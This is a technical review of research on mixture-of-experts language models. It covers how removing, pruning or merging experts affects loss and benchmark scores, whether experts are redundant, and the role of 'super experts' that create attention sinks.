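Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, zeroed experts in one layer at one token position and measured the loss on the next token. One of their tests used OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each and runs 8 per token. They removed the active experts in order of weight, highest first, at 500 positions in each of six layers. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats, for four of these layers.

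| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the five layers tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight experts raised the loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to 9% higher perplexity. In the last layer, removing only two experts raised the loss by more than that. Removing seven from the last layer still had little effect on most tokens, with a median increase below 0.02. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, the loss rose by at least 2.6, which means the correct token kept no more than 7% of its original probability.

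The table shows little sign that the eight experts can substitute for one another, although Engmann and colleagues attribute the small losses to redundancy. If any one expert could replace the others, the first removals would do almost no damage and the last ones a lot. At layer 9, the first two removals did most of the damage and the next five added little. Removing the seven highest-weighted experts also removes most of the routed experts' output at that position, so this layer may matter little for the token. Consistent with this, removing one expert changed the layer's output 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first.

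They ran this progressive test only on OLMoE. In their main test, which also covered Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they checked whether statistics such as how often the router uses an expert predict the damage from removing it. At each of 200 positions per layer, they compared the loss after removing only the highest-ranked active expert with the loss after removing only the lowest-ranked one. None of the four statistics they tested reliably predicted the damage in any of the three models.

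Ranking experts by their weight on the current token worked slightly in OLMoE's last layer and not detectably in the other two models. The OLMoE result is uncertain because it met the 0.01 significance threshold on one statistical test (p = 0.0013) but not on another (p = 0.019), and the researchers dismissed a Qwen result over a similar disagreement. They caution that three architectures are too few to explain why OLMoE differs, and they leave open whether their findings apply to models with fewer, larger experts.

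They also conclude that pruning methods work because removing almost any expert from early layers is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of experts matters a great deal when they are removed from every layer and for every token.

### The right experts, but fewer of them

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested Qwen3.6-35B, which uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. Replacing the router's choices with eight random experts raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.6 to 117, while keeping the router's choices but weighting them equally raised it only to 10. Experts are therefore far from interchangeable in general, although some of the damage comes from the misleading output that random experts add (spoofing) rather than from the loss of the chosen experts.

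However, skipping half of the experts the router chose barely lowered the model's accuracy. Running only the top four in every layer lowered accuracy on MMLU from 81.7% to 81.3%, and on GSM8K from 95.0% to 94.4%. In the larger Qwen3.5-397B, running five experts instead of ten lowered MMLU accuracy from 89.5% to 88.9%.

These results depend on a correction to the weights, in which Chen and Yao divided each probability by the total for the top 16 experts. The usual rescaling instead makes the remaining four weights add up to 1, which gives each expert more weight than it had in training. With that rescaling, the smaller model's MMLU accuracy fell to 77.0%, so much of the apparent damage from removing four experts came from amplifying the ones that remained.

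The dropped experts had the lowest weights, so the model may have worked without them because they contributed little, rather than because other experts compensated. They were still used, though. In samples of 500,000 tokens, no layer of Qwen3.6-35B had more than one expert that never ran.

Different kinds of text use different experts. The 64 experts that each layer used most on Wikipedia text overlapped by 16% with the 64 it used most on code, less than the 25% expected by chance. On code, the router gave 81% of its probability to the half of the experts used most on code, but only 38% to the half used most on Wikipedia.

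Deleting an expert may do no harm because the expert is redundant, meaning that another expert does equally well on the same token. The deleted expert may instead have been rarely needed for the test text. For example, a model that loses half of its experts and still writes good code may have lost experts that matter for other subjects.

### Deleting half of the experts

Lasby and colleagues' pruning method, REAP, scores each expert by its weight times the size of its output, averaged over the tokens that use it, and deletes the lowest-scoring experts in every layer. They removed half the experts from two very large models without retraining. The table gives the models' scores in percent.

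| Ability tested | Qwen3-Coder-480B, intact | Half removed | Kimi K2, intact | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-Bench) | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Using tools | 69.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 56.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

Coding performance barely fell, but Kimi K2 lost nearly 14 points on multiple-choice questions, and its multi-turn tool use score fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. Deleting the least frequently used half of the experts instead reduced both models' SWE-Bench scores to zero.

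The text used to score the experts included code and examples of tool use. When Lasby and colleagues scored experts on general web text instead, coding accuracy fell sharply in the models they compared, in some cases to zero. Many of the experts deleted in the successful runs were therefore probably rarely needed for coding, rather than copies of the remaining experts.

Ali and colleagues found a similar dependence in three smaller models. After they replaced a quarter of the experts with constant outputs, the models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their coding scores. But when they used mathematics problems to choose which experts to remove and let the router pick substitutes, OLMoE kept 97% of its GSM8K score without half of its experts.

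### Merging experts

If two experts were identical, engineers could merge them into one without any loss. Lasby and colleagues derive the approximate error from merging experts i and j as

error ≈ average of (gᵢ + gⱼ)² × variance of r × average of ‖Eᵢ − Eⱼ‖²

where r is expert i's share of their combined weight. The last factor is zero for identical experts. In practice, merging often does much more harm than deletion. Qwen3-30B scored 55.8% on coding when intact, 54.1% after REAP deleted half of its experts, and 36% to 40% after two merging methods reduced the number of experts by half.

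*Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared REAP, which deletes experts, with a newer merging method on tasks from a web-hosting company. With a quarter of its experts removed, a later version of Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its quality on writing tasks under REAP and 62.5% under merging. When REAP deleted half of the experts, the model kept 70.3% on writing tasks and 99.1% on simpler ones, such as putting a product in a category. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a model of similar size, kept only 42.8% on writing tasks and 79.9% on the simpler ones. The poor result from merging means that copies can't be common among the experts the method grouped, but a few pairs could still exist because it combined up to 16 experts at a time.

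Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, argue that experts overlap substantially. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B, the effective number of independent directions among the experts' average outputs was at most 63% to 65% of the number of experts. But this measure also falls when some experts have larger outputs than others. For example, two experts with average outputs of length 3 and 1 in unrelated directions count as only 1.4 directions, although neither can replace the other.

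### Groups of experts in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether groups of experts serve particular abilities in Command A+, an open 218-billion-parameter model that Cohere released in 2026. Each layer of the model runs 8 of its 128 experts, plus a shared one. The researchers chose 16 experts for each of three languages and three abilities, such as mathematics, and made one group at a time unavailable to the router.

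Only the Arabic group passed the strictest test. Hiding it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, compared with a limit of 0.64 for random groups of 16, and raised the loss on other languages by at most 0.43. An English-only test would therefore have missed most of the damage. One of the other groups failed because hiding it did no more damage than random removal, and the rest failed because hiding them did too much harm to other languages or abilities.

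Salomone and colleagues identify experts by number without naming a layer, and they seem to have masked the same numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next, so this procedure could have obscured real groups of experts.

They also hid up to 32 of the experts that different kinds of text shared most. Accuracy on 80 exam questions fell gradually by about 11 points, which they interpret as a sign of redundancy. But 11 points is a considerable loss, and the figure is imprecise with so few questions.

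### Super experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few experts that were essential to the models they tested. They compared skipping these experts with skipping the same number of randomly chosen ones. The table gives average test scores in percent, and the set of tests differs between rows.

| Model | Super experts | All experts | Intact | Without super experts | Without random experts |
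|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, answering directly | 3 | 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning first | 3 | 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |

Like the super weights in dense models, super experts write extremely large numbers into the residual stream, mainly at the first token of a text. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to that token, which Su and colleagues call an attention sink. Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B reduced its heads' attention to that token by about 90%. This affects every later token, and reasoning may have suffered most because errors can build up over a long answer.

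Because super experts work mainly on the first token, a count of how often the router uses each expert can make them look unimportant. Ali and colleagues used such a count to choose half of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 832 of them, for deletion. These included a super expert, and deleting them all made the model collapse. When they kept the super expert and deleted the other 831, average accuracy on nine tests was about 60%, compared with 67% for the intact model.
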